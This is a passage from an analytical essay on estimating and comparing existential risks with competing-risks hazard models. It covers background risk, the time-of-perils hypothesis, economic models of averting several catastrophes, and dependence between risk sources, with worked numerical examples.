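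- They started from a study of accidents in laboratories that make dangerous viruses more transmissible. They scaled it up to cover deliberate misuse and research outside the United States, and assumed that one resulting pandemic in 10,000 would be an existential catastrophe. In this model they also counted a permanent collapse of civilisation.
- They extrapolated from the death tolls of past terrorist attacks and wars, which follow a power law, meaning that the frequency falls by a fixed factor with each tenfold increase in deaths. They assumed that one in ten biological attacks or wars that killed more than five billion people would lead to extinction.

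The formula multiplies the chance of extinction in one century by all of the next 1.6 million years. In effect, it assumes that if humanity avoids biological extinction this century, it will not die out from any other cause or from a later pandemic.

Thorstad replaces L with an expected value. Ten billion people live 10^12 life-years in a century, so if the total risk is r in every century, the expected future is

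E[L] = 10^12 × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …]

He sums over 10,000 centuries, after which the terms are negligible at the risks he considers. He then splits the total risk r into a biological part b and everything else. A programme that lowers b by 1% for one century saves 10^12 × 0.01b/r life-years. The next table compares the resulting costs with the original ones.

| Basis for N | Extinctions per century | Original cost per life-year | Cost if r = 1% | Cost if r = 20% |
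|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.0005 to 0.02 | $0.125 to $5 | $25 to $500 | $250 to $10,000 |
| Laboratory research | 0.0000016 to 0.00008 | $31 to $1,600 | $3,000 to $150,000 | $60,000 to $3.1 million |
| Power law | 0.00005 to 0.00014 | $18 to $50 | $1,800 to $5,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |

The survey row differs from Thorstad's because it corrects two errors. He prints the lower estimate of N as 0.005, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie have 0.0005, so his upper costs are ten times too low. Correcting this strengthens his argument. He also prints $13 as the lowest cost at a total risk of 1%, but it should be $25 because the biological risk cannot exceed the total.

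Thorstad compares the results with about $100 per life-year, his rough figure for the best global health charities. The original estimates are mostly below that. The revised estimates are below it only at the favourable end of the survey row, and only if the total risk is 1% a century. In the original estimates, preventing extinction was also at least 100 times as cost-effective as preventing ordinary biological attacks. Preventing even the largest of those attacks cost $250,000 or more per life-year saved. With a total risk of 20%, the less favourable of the revised laboratory estimates are higher than $250,000.

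In another version, he assumes the programme lowers biological risk by 1% in every century from now on. Its benefit is then 10^12 × 0.01b/[r(r − 0.01b)], which is roughly proportional to 1/r². At a total risk of 20%, the costs are one-fifth of those in the last column of the table. At a total risk of 1%, they are almost the same as the originals, but only by coincidence, because 1/r² is then 10,000, which is also the number of centuries that Millett and Snyder-Beattie's figure of 10^16 life-years would last. This version overstates the programme's benefit, since the $250 billion buys protection for only one century, so the single-century costs are a fairer test of what Millett and Snyder-Beattie proposed.

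In the running example, biological extinction has a cumulative hazard of 0.03 over the century, somewhat above the highest survey figure, and the total risk is 13%. Cutting the biological hazard by 1% for a century costs about $125 per life-year. If survivors were safe for 1,000 centuries, the same programme would cost about $1 per life-year. Thorstad is right that the conclusion depends on the assumption of later safety, and that the original calculation included it without argument.

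Some arguments for the programme hold even with background risk. A constant hazard reduces the value of later years just as a discount rate does, and the hazards in the running example amount to a rate of only 0.14%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie tried rates of 1% and 5%. With discounting, their survey-based costs rise to between $770 and $52,000 per life-year, still below the $100,000 that rich countries commonly accept in health care. Their two more conservative models exceed that threshold, with costs of $110,000 or more. They conclude that even people who care only about the near term should pay to reduce a biological extinction risk above 0.0001 a year. The invented biological hazard here is three times that. The answer therefore depends on how likely biological extinction is, rather than on forecasts for the next million years.

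Thorstad argues that people who want more money for preventing extinction usually say the danger is very high, but that permanently high danger weakens their case because it shortens the future that the money could save. Critics who call the danger low may therefore strengthen the case for spending. Thorstad acknowledges in a note that lower background risk might make the remaining risk harder to reduce.

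### The time-of-perils reply

The usual reply is the *time of perils* hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will become very low for good if humanity survives the near future. The astronomer Carl Sagan made the idea famous, and Ord defends a version of it. If it is true, the present risk can be high while the future remains long, and the calculation with 1,000 safe centuries is roughly right. Thorstad accepts that this follows. He regards the hypothesis as the only clearly viable way to combine a high present risk with an astronomical value for reducing it, but he doubts that it is true.

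Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that humanity has a chance of avoiding catastrophe for ever only if the hazard, added up over the whole future, is finite. A hazard that keeps falling can still fail this condition. If it falls in proportion to 1/t, the years from 100 to 200 add as much to the total as the years from 1,000 to 2,000, and the total grows without limit. If it falls in proportion to 1/t², the total is finite and humanity may survive.

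They also give a reason to expect such a fall. As people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying. A society that weighs the two will at first accept dangerous technologies and later spend heavily on safety. If the benefit of extra consumption shrinks quickly enough, the hazard rises, peaks and then falls fast enough for long-term survival to be possible. Thorstad criticised the model in an earlier draft of their paper, and they believe the current version answers his criticism.

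Their model has one hazard for all the dangers that humans create, and one policy that lowers it. It therefore assumes that the dangers all fall together, which is the assumption most in need of defence. Hazards add, so the total can become very low only if *every* source does. If one source keeps a constant hazard h_k, humanity can expect to last at most 1/h_k years. For example, a society might become rich enough to make its laboratories safe while its nuclear arsenals stayed on alert, and the nuclear hazard alone would then limit how long it could expect to last.

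The next table shows how much this matters in the running example. AI's hazard is again zero for this century, and the rows differ only in which sources survivors face afterwards, with or without the policy.

| Sources that remain after this century | Expected future of survivors, in centuries | Gain from removing AI this century, in centuries |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 7.1 | 0.70 |
| Biological, nuclear and natural | 25 | 2.3 |
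| Nuclear and natural | 99 | 9.1 |
| Natural only | 10,000 | 914 |

If AI becomes permanently safe after this century but nothing else changes, the gain is 2.3 centuries, a small part of the 91 centuries in the earlier calculation. A gain of 91 centuries requires a total hazard of 0.00001 a year. In the example, nuclear war alone has ten times that hazard, which would have to fall by a factor of 11 even if the risks from AI and disease were gone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave natural disasters out of their model, and point out that avoiding human-made catastrophes forever would mean surviving until a natural one.

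The gain is large only if safety also arrives soon. If the present hazards last ten centuries before survivors become safe, removing the AI hazard for the first century gains only about 26 centuries, because humanity may well die out in one of the other nine. If they last fifty centuries, the gain is about 0.8 of a century, barely more than if safety never came.

Safety must also be permanent. If the hazards fell to zero but returned to present levels for one century in every ten, survivors could expect roughly 70 centuries, and the gain from removing the AI hazard this century would be about 6.5 centuries. Thorstad describes this as a problem of coordination between generations. Each generation bears only a small part of the loss from extinction, and nobody alive today can punish a careless generation in the future. He calculates that if humanity were aiming for an average risk of one in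 a million, a single generation that ran a one in ten risk would use up the allowance of 100,000 others.

People who defend the hypothesis usually name an event that would cause all this. A comment on the EA Forum post *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, which presents Thorstad's argument about background risk, mentions three. Humanity might settle many star systems, so that no local disaster could reach everyone. Advanced AI might either cause extinction or greatly reduce the risk of it, a possibility that belongs with models in which AI changes the other hazards. A "singleton", a single authority with effective control of the world, might keep the peace.

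These events would protect against some sources better than others. Distance between stars is an excellent defence against asteroids and a good one against nuclear war and most diseases, but it may be a poor defence against hostile AI, which could travel wherever people can. A world government could end nuclear rivalry, but it would also have to prevent every individual from releasing a pathogen and keep control of its own AI systems. Anyone who relies on one of these events therefore needs a separate argument for each source, not only for the largest.

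The same commenter makes a better point, that nobody knows enough to call it extremely unlikely that extinction risk will fall close to zero in the next century or two. Even a small chance of this matters in expected value. If there is a 1% chance that survivors will be safe for 1,000 centuries, and a 99% chance that the present hazards will persist, removing the risk from AI for a century gains 1.6 centuries, more than double the gain without that chance. At 10%, it gains 9.8 centuries. This also weakens Thorstad's reply to Bostrom, because the risk per century has to be one or two in a million only if it is constant. If humanity would have a 1% chance of lasting a billion years after surviving this century, raising its chance of surviving this century by one in a million would raise its chance of lasting a billion years by one in a hundred million.

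*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, an online reply to Thorstad's paper, cites an estimate of 10^52 future people. With a future that large, almost all the value of preventing extinction comes from scenarios in which humanity reaches safety, even if those scenarios are extremely improbable. Thorstad notes that some philosophers reject basing decisions on such small probabilities, though his own argument does not depend on their view.

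### How much a safe future would contain

Even without any hazard, a future of 1,000 centuries need not be worth 1,000 times as much as the present century. Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears, who assume that birth rates settle at about 1.66 children per woman. The population then shrinks, and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. That is about as many as would live in two or three centuries if ten billion people were alive at a time and each lived a hundred years. On this projection, saving 9.14% of the future gains at most about 0.3 of a century at that population, even if survivors are perfectly safe. Thorstad grants that such long projections may be wrong.

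He applies a similar test to a far more optimistic model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney. In it, a million dollars can either buy 10,000 healthy years of life now or slightly raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. If humanity survives, it then spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light, and the value of the future grows with the number of stars it settles. Extinction can still happen during this expansion, at a constant rate. Spending the money on survival does more good than spending it on health only if that rate is below 0.000135 a year.

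The hazards in the running example add up to about ten times this limit, and without AI they are still three times the limit. The total falls below it, to 0.000101, only when both AI and disease are removed. Thorstad then assumes slower settlement, with each colony needing a thousand years to fill up before its people move on to another star about five light-years away. This lowers the limit to 0.0000145 a year, and in the running example nuclear war must be removed as well. So whether it is worth protecting humanity from one danger for the next thousand years can depend on whether somebody else has dealt with two or three others by then.

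Background risk matters most when people compare preventing extinction with other good causes, such as bed nets against malaria, and much less when they choose which source of extinction to reduce. If one policy makes AI safer, another prevents pandemics, and both reduce the extinction hazard by the same amount in the same years, they are worth the same, whether the world stays dangerous forever or becomes safe next century.

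## Economic models of facing several catastrophes at once

A society that pays to avert one catastrophe has less money left for everything else, including averting the next. Economic models that include this cost differ on whether averting one catastrophe strengthens or weakens the case for averting another, mainly because some concern disasters that people survive and others concern death.

### Catastrophes that destroy income

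*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) models a society that faces several kinds of catastrophe, such as pandemics, nuclear terrorism and a climate disaster. Each kind occurs at random, at its own average rate, and can happen more than once. Every catastrophe permanently destroys a random share of consumption, which otherwise grows steadily. Unlike in a competing-risks model, one catastrophe never rules out another, because humanity always survives.

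Society can eliminate any kind of catastrophe by permanently giving up a share τ of its consumption. The benefit of eliminating it is society's *willingness to pay*, w, which is the largest share of consumption it would permanently give up to do so. If there were only one kind of catastrophe, society should eliminate it whenever w is larger than τ.

With several kinds of catastrophe, the answer depends on how much more an extra dollar matters to poor people than to rich ones. The model measures this by relative risk aversion, η, which economists usually put between 2 and 5. When η is 2, the utility of consumption C is −1/C. A fall in consumption from 1 to 0.5 then lowers utility by one unit, and a further fall to 0.25 lowers it by two more.

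Martin and Pindyck illustrate the problem with an example of two catastrophes that are certain to strike on a known future date unless society averts them. Each would halve consumption. Society would pay 40% of its consumption to avert one and 60% to avert both. If averting each costs 35%, both projects pass their own cost-benefit test, but society should carry out only one.

| Catastrophes averted | Consumption today | Future consumption | Total utility |
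|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Before costs, averting the first catastrophe raises future consumption from 0.25 to 0.5, which adds two units of utility. Averting the second raises it from 0.5 to 1, which adds only one unit, because the extra consumption goes to people who are already fairly comfortable rather than severely poor. Once one catastrophe has been averted, society would pay only 33% to avert the other, which is less than the 35% it costs.

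Background risk therefore *raises* willingness to pay in this model. If society cannot avert one catastrophe, people in the future will probably be poorer, and a further loss will hurt them more. Martin and Pindyck show that this holds whenever η is above 1.

### Benefits add, costs multiply

To find the best set of projects when catastrophes arrive at random, Martin and Pindyck convert each project's benefit and cost into units of utility:

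B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1

K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1

Society should then choose the set of catastrophes that makes V as large as possible, where

V = (1 + the sum of the Bs) / (the product of the (1 + K)s)

The sum and the product cover only the catastrophes that society averts. If it averts none, V is 1.

The benefits add for much the same reason that hazards do. Total utility in the model depends on a sum with one term for each kind of catastrophe, equal to its arrival rate multiplied by its average damage to utility. Eliminating one kind removes its term and leaves the others unchanged. The costs multiply because each project takes a share of the consumption left by the previous ones. After projects that cost 20% and 10%, society keeps 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of its consumption.

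In one of the paper's examples, η is 2 and there are three catastrophes. Society would pay half its consumption to avert the first, which costs a third, so B is 1 and K is 0.5. It would pay three-eighths to avert either of the others, which cost a fifth each, so B is 0.6 and K is 0.25 for each.

| Catastrophes averted | V |
|---|---|
| Second only | 1.6 / 1.25 = 1.28 |
| First only | 2 / 1.5 = 1.33 |
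| All three | 3.2 / 2.34 = 1.37 |
| First and second | 2.6 / 1.875 = 1.39 |
| Second and third | 2.2 / 1.5625 = 1.41 |

When η is 2, a V of 1.41 is worth as much as 41% more consumption forever. The best policy leaves out the first project, even though all three projects pass their own tests and the first is the best single project. A government that started with the first project and then added the next best would stop at a V of 1.39. To be sure of finding the best policy, it would have to compare every combination of projects.

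A further project is worth adding only if its ratio B/K exceeds 1 plus the sum of the Bs of the projects already chosen. Once the first project is chosen, the second needs a ratio above 2 and has 2.4, so it is worth adding. The third also has 2.4 but needs more than 2.6. The required ratio rises because people who no longer face the first catastrophe gain less from averting the next. Martin and Pindyck attribute the rise partly to the money already spent, which leaves people poorer and makes further sacrifices more painful. But that cost scales the later project's gains and losses equally, so it cancels out.

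The ordinary test, w greater than τ, gives the right answer when η equals 1. It also works for a few small projects. Martin and Pindyck (2014) note in a working-paper version of *Averting Catastrophes* that society should avert all three catastrophes in the example if every cost and benefit were small enough. But many small projects can add up to a large one. If there are many catastrophes, and averting each one is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%, society should avert about 17 of them when η is 2 and only six when η is 4.

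Martin and Pindyck also apply the rule to seven real dangers, with estimates they describe as speculative. When η is 2, society should avert pandemics, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not earthquakes or a climate catastrophe. When η is 4, it should avert the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. The climate catastrophe gains priority because higher risk aversion gives more weight to large losses, and they assume it has only a 0.4% chance of happening each year but destroys a fifth of consumption on average.

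The analysis leaves out nuclear war and asteroids. The model also cannot handle extinction, because with η above 1, utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. The model therefore implies that society would give up almost everything to remove even a tiny chance of losing all its consumption.

### Catastrophes that kill

Some disasters kill many people but leave the survivors about as rich as before. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed 4% to 5% of the population of Europe and the United States and had little effect on output. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2020) models pandemics of this kind alongside economic disasters.

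They value deaths using the *value of a statistical life*, which economists infer from choices such as how much extra pay people demand for a dangerous job. Estimates average about seven times a person's lifetime consumption. If η is 2, one death is as bad as an 88% fall in one person's consumption, and a pandemic that kills 5% of people is as bad as a 26% fall in everyone's consumption.

Including deaths makes prevention much more valuable. Martin and Pindyck find that society should be willing to pay more than 10% of its consumption to avoid major pandemics. Each threat still raises the amount society would pay to avert the other, and society would pay less to avert both than the sum of what it would pay to avert each alone.

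An example with invented numbers shows the size of these effects. Suppose pandemics strike once every 50 years on average and kill an average of 5% of people, while economic disasters are equally frequent and destroy an average of 25% of consumption. With η at 2, a constant population, and growth and discounting both at 2% a year, the paper's formulas give a willingness to pay of 18% to avert the pandemics, 28% to avert the economic disasters and 39% to avert both. If there were no economic disasters, society would pay only 15% to avert the pandemics.

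The benefits no longer add exactly. In this example, the separate benefits in units of utility are 0.226 and 0.396, which sum to 0.622, but the benefit of averting both catastrophes is 0.634. It is larger because people saved from a pandemic also enjoy the consumption saved from economic disasters.

The model still does not apply to extinction. The value of a statistical life comes from people's choices about small risks, and Martin and Pindyck warn that people might pay far more to avoid certain death. They also reason that a dead person's wealth still benefits heirs, but extinction would leave no heirs.

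### Nobody dies twice

*Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks* (Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin, 1999) argues that programmes against single diseases do more good than they appear to, because they change how people deal with other diseases. Critics sometimes call such programmes wasteful because the people they save will soon die of something else.

Suppose heart disease would kill a man at 60 and cancer would kill him at 61. Preventing the cancer alone would gain him nothing, so he has little reason to try. If a public programme cures his heart disease, preventing the cancer becomes worthwhile. *Health investment complementarities under competing risks*, by Dow, Philipson and colleagues, gives an earlier version of the argument, in which people avoid spending on any cause of death except the most immediate, and so tend to equalise their risks from different causes. A programme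 that removes one risk therefore encourages them to reduce the others.

This effect is in addition to the complementarity of permanent cuts described earlier, in which the other hazards stayed the same. Here the other hazards also fall, because people respond to their longer life expectancy.

The evidence comes from vaccination against neonatal tetanus, an infection that kills newborn babies, under the World Health Organization's Expanded Programme on Immunization. Holmes, Philipson and colleagues (1995) analysed data on these vaccinations in *Death, Tetanus and Aerobics*, an early version of the same research. Tetanus vaccine does not protect against other diseases, so if vaccination also reduces other risks to a child, a likely reason is that the family changed its behaviour. They found such spillovers between causes of death linked by behaviour rather than biology, and concluded that the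 programme's total effect on mortality was larger than its effect on tetanus.

Careful parents may be more likely both to accept vaccines and to take other precautions, and a test of this kind has to rule out that explanation. Even if it does, a result about families protecting their own children is weaker evidence about governments, which may not spend more on preventing pandemics just because the danger of nuclear war has fallen.

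### When one kind of prevention replaces another

Chang (2002), in *A Theory of Health Investment under Competing Mortality Risks*, finds the conclusion plausible but shows that the argument for it works only if people know when each disease would kill them. When they don't, reducing any of the hazards increases their life expectancy, so they have no reason to make the risks equal. In one of Chang's examples, spending x on a disease lowers its hazard to a/x, where a is a constant. The best plan then spends on each disease in proportion to its remaining hazard, so a disease with four times the remaining hazard of another gets four times the money.

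In Chang's model, a person divides a fixed amount of wealth between prevention and consumption. Preventing one disease makes preventing another more valuable because the person has more years of life to protect. Three other effects discourage further prevention. Spending on the first disease leaves less for consumption, so cutting consumption further hurts more. A longer life also takes more money to support. And because the same wealth has to cover more years, each extra year is less enjoyable.

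If the first effect outweighs the other three combined for every pair of diseases, all kinds of prevention are complements, so a cheaper treatment for one disease leads people to spend more on preventing the others. Otherwise, some kinds of prevention may be substitutes, and a cheaper treatment for one disease may lead people to buy less protection against another.

Chang considers a case with constant hazards in which the utility of consumption is C^(1−α), with α between 0 and 1. Like η in the earlier model, α measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. His formulas imply that when people divide their wealth optimally, the first effect dominates if α is below one half. If α is above one half, a cheaper treatment can still increase all kinds of prevention, but only because it leaves people with more money. Complementarity is therefore weakest for people who find it most painful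 to cut their consumption.

### Extinction risk and impatience

People who might die before they can enjoy their savings have a reason to spend now. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, ask whether the risk of human extinction has the same effect. Let m be the yearly probability that a person dies and M the yearly probability that humanity goes extinct. A purely selfish person multiplies next year's utility by (1 − m)(1 − M) and doesn't care which of the two risks is higher.

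The two risks affect someone who values their descendants' consumption as much as their own differently. If births balance deaths, others will be alive to consume whatever this person saves, so m drops out and the multiplier is 1 − M. Having children protects a family line against the death of any one member, but not against extinction. People who come to believe extinction is more likely therefore become less patient. Growiec and Prettner conclude that they also become less willing to invest in preventing extinction, which makes it even more likely.

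They allow one exception. People who believe that a project will lower the risk of extinction can support it and become more patient at the same time. This exception is large, since it covers almost any proposal to prevent extinction.

In the running example, the total hazard is 0.0014 a year. Suppose that people also discount the future by 2% a year for reasons other than extinction. The whole future is then worth about as much to them as 47 years of present life, and halving the hazard for one year is worth about 12 days. If every hazard were ten times as high, the future would be worth only about 29 years, but halving the hazard for one year would be worth about 75 days, because it would remove ten times as much risk. A project that removed the same absolute amount of risk in both cases would be worth less at the higher hazard.

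The paradox is more convincing when the danger comes from one source and the project targets another. If AI's hazard alone rose tenfold, the future would be worth 33 years instead of 47. A given reduction in the biological hazard would then be worth 30% less, even though disease would be as dangerous as before. Returning AI's hazard to its original level would restore the incentive to reduce the biological hazard, so on this point the model is consistent with Dow and colleagues.

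Growiec and Prettner suggest that impatience helps explain why governments spend so little on preventing extinction. But they also say that governments act as though the risk were close to zero. If so, extinction risk cannot be making those governments impatient, and their disbelief in the risk better explains the low spending.

### Why the models disagree

A change to Martin and Pindyck's two-catastrophe example shows where the disagreement comes from. In the changed version, each danger has an independent 50% chance of ending humanity before the future date, instead of halving future consumption. The probability of survival is 0.25 if society averts neither danger, 0.5 if it averts one and 1 if it averts both. Future consumption in the original example, before costs, takes the same three values. The next table gives the gain in future utility from averting the first danger and then the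 second, counting life at today's consumption as 1 in the last row.

| What the dangers threaten | Gain from averting the first | Gain from averting the second |
|---|---|---|
| Income, with η = 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Income, with η = 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Survival | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The second project is worth half as much as the first if people survive the dangers and η is 2, but twice as much if the dangers are terminal. A survivable catastrophe leaves behind poor people who badly need protection from the next one, whereas extinction leaves nobody to protect. A nuclear war could have either outcome, so both kinds of reasoning can apply to it.

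The same contrast appears when a single danger is partly reduced. In Martin and Pindyck's model, society would pay more than half as much to halve a catastrophe's rate as to eliminate it, so the first half of the cut is worth more than the second. When the danger is terminal, as in the running example, the second half of a permanent cut is worth more.

Adding costs to the terminal version reverses Martin and Pindyck's result. Suppose again that each project takes 35% of consumption, and let the utility of being alive be the square root of consumption. Total utility is 1.25 if society does nothing, 1.21 if it averts one danger and 1.30 if it averts both. Each project fails a cost-benefit test on its own, but the two together are worth doing.

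This depends on how the projects share a budget. The calculation assumes that the second project costs 35% of the consumption left after the first. If each costs 35% of the original consumption instead, the two together leave 30% of it, total utility falls to 1.10, and society does best by doing nothing. The same change makes averting both catastrophes worse than averting neither in Martin and Pindyck's original example. Budget effects this strong require very expensive projects. The biosecurity programme that Millett and Snyder-Beattie assessed would cost only a few thousandths of 1% of world output each year. It would leave the world almost as much money for reducing other risks, though a charity with a fixed budget would still have to choose which risks to fund work on.

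Who pays also matters. A family whose child gets a free vaccine can spend its own money on other precautions, while the person in Chang's model has to pay for everything. When the payer's own life is at stake, the timing of the payment matters too. Suppose a man pays to reduce one risk of death with money he could use only if he survived. A second risk lowers the value of reducing the first, because he may die anyway, but it lowers the value of the money by the same proportion. The most he would pay therefore does not depend on the size of the second risk, and the complementarity disappears. If he pays by consuming less today, he bears the full cost whether or not he survives, and the complementarity remains. Preventing extinction is closer to the second case, because it uses labour and equipment that people could otherwise use now.

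## Correlated and interacting sources

The calculations so far have mostly treated the sources as independent, so that finding out whether AI would end humanity by some date gives no clue about whether disease would. *Dependence* is any relation between sources that makes their joint probability differ from the product of their separate probabilities. It can arise in at least four ways:

- Nobody knows how fragile civilisation is. If it is more fragile than people think, every source is more dangerous than people think.
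- A single shock, such as a world war, can set off several sources at once.
- One source can raise another's hazard, as when a nuclear war destroys the hospitals that would have contained an epidemic.
- Several disasters that people could survive one at a time can be fatal together.

The cause-specific hazards still add up to the total hazard in all these cases. Dependence matters when someone combines net probabilities into a total or asks what would happen if one source disappeared.

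### Bounds on the total risk

Suppose each of two sources has a 10% net probability of ending humanity this century. The total risk depends on how likely it is that both would do so in the same future.

| Relation between the two sources | Total risk | Gain from removing one | Further gain from removing the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| They coincide fully | 10% | 0 points | 10 points |
| They are independent | 19% | 9 points | 10 points |
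| They exclude each other | 20% | 10 points | 10 points |

If the sources coincide fully, removing one may delay extinction, but the other still causes it before the century ends. The whole gain comes from removing the second, which is an extreme case of complementarity. If the sources exclude each other, no future contains both dangers, so each removal gains the full 10 points. This could happen if, for example, a nuclear war would destroy the industry that dangerous AI needs.

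For any number of sources, the total risk is at least the largest net probability and at most the sum of them all. In the running example, the total is between 9.5% and 13.5%, and it is 13.1% if the sources are independent. With every hazard ten times as high, the range is 63.2% to 98.7%, and the total under independence is 75.4%. When the risks are small, the total under independence is close to the upper limit, so assuming independence can overstate the risk by a lot but understate it only slightly.

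According to *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of readers' notes on Ord's book, he recommends checking whether such assumptions matter by treating the risks first as independent, then as fully correlated, then as fully anticorrelated, and comparing the results. The next table compares these three cases for the running example. Full correlation here means that in every future where a smaller source would end humanity, each larger source would too.

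| Source removed | Gain if fully correlated | Gain if independent | Gain if anticorrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 6.6 points | 9.1 points | 9.5 points |
| Biological | 0 | 2.6 points | 3.0 points |
| Nuclear | 0 | 0.9 points | 1.0 point |
| Natural | 0 | 0.009 points | 0.010 points |

Given these hazards, AI ranks first under all three assumptions, but the ranking of the other three sources depends on the assumption. Under full correlation, removing any of those three has no benefit while AI remains.

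Ord expects "some positive correlation between most pairs of risks". Other parts of his chapter suggest why. He thinks a war between great powers would increase existential risk, and that strong institutions for avoiding such risk would reduce it. A shared cause or defence makes several risks rise and fall together. The readers who wrote the notes ask whether anyone can estimate these correlations reliably. Ord's check is attractive mainly because it does not require such an estimate. But it assumes that removing one source leaves the others as dangerous as before, which is false for some of the relations below.

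### Shared uncertainty about fragility

Suppose half of all possible worlds are fragile and half are robust. Each of two sources has an 18% chance of ending humanity this century in a fragile world and a 2% chance in a robust one. Within each kind of world, the sources are independent. Nobody knows which kind of world this is, so each source has an average probability of 10%.

Humanity escapes both sources with probability 0.82² in a fragile world and 0.98² in a robust one, so the total risk is 32.8% in the first and 4.0% in the second. The average is 18.4%, compared with 19% if the two sources were independent. Removing one source leaves a 10% risk, which reduces the total by 8.4 percentage points instead of 9.

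That difference is small given such large uncertainty about fragility, but it grows with the number of sources. Ten independent sources of 10% each would give a total risk of 65%, compared with 52% if all ten depended on fragility in the same way.

The effect on the distant future is larger, because surviving is evidence that the world is robust. People who get through the first century should lower their probability of living in a fragile world from 50% to 41%, and should expect a risk of 15.8% in the next century. Humanity's chance of surviving ten centuries is 34%, almost all of it from robust worlds, whereas compounding the original 18.4% risk would give 13%. Humanity's expected lifetime is 14.2 centuries, compared with 5.4 if the risk were known to be 18.4% per century. Thorstad's argument that high risk makes the future short is therefore weaker for people who are unsure how high the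 risk is.

People might also be able to make a fragile world robust, which would cut the total risk from 18.4% to 4.0%. This reduction of 14.4 percentage points is much larger than the reduction from removing either source, but it would not appear in a list of sources ranked by probability.

### Common shocks

In a great-power war, both sides might launch nuclear weapons and release engineered pathogens. Marshall and Olkin published a model for events like this in 1967, which Volf describes in *On competing risks and problem of identification*. It has three independent kinds of event. One triggers only source A, at rate λ₁, another triggers only source B, at rate λ₂, and a shared shock triggers both, at rate λ₃.

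Source A alone has a hazard of λ₁ + λ₃, and source B alone has a hazard of λ₂ + λ₃. Adding these would count the shared shock twice. The total hazard is λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃, and the proportion of extinctions in which both sources strike at the same moment is

λ₃ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃)

Suppose that each of two sources has a hazard of 0.001 a year on its own, and that half of this comes from a shock they share. The total hazard is then 0.0015 a year, which gives a 13.9% risk over a century. Independent sources with the same separate hazards would give 18.1%. With the shared shock, both sources strike together in a third of extinctions.

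Removing source A lowers the total hazard by only 0.0005, because the shared shock would still end humanity through source B. Preventing the shock lowers the hazard by the same amount and leaves both sources in place. If the shock is a war, and preventing it is cheaper than removing a source, then preventing it is the better use of money, even though war is not listed as a source.

A common shock also makes it harder to assign each extinction to one source, as a competing-risks model requires. An extinction caused by bombs and pathogens together, for example, has two sources. The simplest solution is to count the common shock as a separate source.

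### One source raising another's hazard

A nuclear war that leaves survivors could still make their extinction more likely. Suppose that, in the running example, such a war has a 20% chance of occurring at the start of the century and would multiply the biological hazard by five for the rest of the century. The cumulative biological hazard is then 0.03 without a war and 0.15 with one. The net probability of biological extinction rises from 3.0% to about 5.2%.

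When the sources interact, removing nuclear war would raise humanity's chance of surviving the century by 2.8 percentage points, compared with 0.9 when they do not. Most of the benefit comes from preventing extinctions that would be listed under disease in a table of incidences. Removing AI would still raise the chance of survival more, by 8.9 points, but this is about three times the gain from removing nuclear war, down from ten times without the interaction.

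Ord distinguishes risk factors, which increase existential risk, from *security factors*, which reduce it. His main example of a risk factor is great-power war. He guesses that about a tenth of the existential risk over the next hundred years would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight each other. Since he puts the total risk at one in six, war contributes more than a percentage point by his estimate, more than most of the individual dangers he considers. His figures for those dangers already include this contribution, so adding it to them would count it twice.

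*A critique of The Precipice*, written by four readers for a contest in criticising influential work, faults the book for giving no way to weigh risk factors against direct risks. They imagine one person prioritising AI because of its high probability and another prioritising nuclear war because it is nearer in time and would also make humanity more vulnerable to other risks. A hazard model can at least express both considerations in the same unit, as in the figures of 8.9 and 2.8 points. But the 2.8 depends on the invented multiplier of five, and nobody has measured the true multiplier.

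An event from one source can also lower the hazard from another. A war that destroyed chip factories, for example, would probably lower the hazard from AI for some years. Advanced AI might raise or lower all the other hazards, and that possibility needs separate models.

### Disasters that are fatal only together

The EA Forum's *Compound existential risk* defines the term as an existential risk that arises from two or more distinct events. It illustrates this with the deadliest accident in aviation history, an example from Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg. Two planes collided on a runway at an airport crowded with flights diverted after a terrorist attack at another airport. Because of the congestion, planes could no longer use separate routes for taxiing and take-off. Neither the attack nor the crowding would have killed the passengers on its own.

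A small calculation shows how such combinations contribute to the hazard. Suppose that two kinds of disaster strike at random, at rates a and b, and that the world needs L years to recover from either. The rate at which one kind strikes while the world is recovering from the other is approximately

2 × a × b × L

Two kinds of disaster that never cause human extinction separately may cause it when they overlap. If each kind occurs once a century on average and recovery takes ten years, an overlap happens about once in 500 years. If one overlap in ten causes extinction, the combination adds 0.0002 a year to the extinction hazard, which is twice the nuclear hazard in the running example.

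When it takes both disasters to end humanity, removing either one removes the whole of this hazard, and removing the other gains nothing more on this path. When two sources coincide fully and each would be enough to end humanity, removing the first gains nothing until the second is also removed. This difference matters even though people might describe the disasters as "correlated" in both cases. When both disasters are needed, halving the recovery time also halves the hazard without preventing any disaster.

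### What a record of deaths cannot show

Even with millions of deaths to study, medical statisticians cannot measure dependence between causes from death records alone. Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, imagines that each patient has a separate date of death for each cause, the date on which that cause would kill if it were the only one. The records show only the earliest of these dates and the cause it belongs to. Tsiatis proved that whatever the records contain, some model with independent causes will fit them perfectly.

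The result is known as the Cox–Tsiatis theorem because the statistician David Cox had reached it earlier. To prove it, we calculate every cause-specific hazard from the record, then construct a model in which the causes are independent and each has its calculated hazard. The model's cumulative incidences match those in the record because the formula for incidence uses only the cause-specific hazards. The construction works whether or not the real causes are related.

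Tsiatis's example shows what this means for removing a source. Let the probability that source A would strike later than time s and source B later than time t be

exp(−as − bt − cst)

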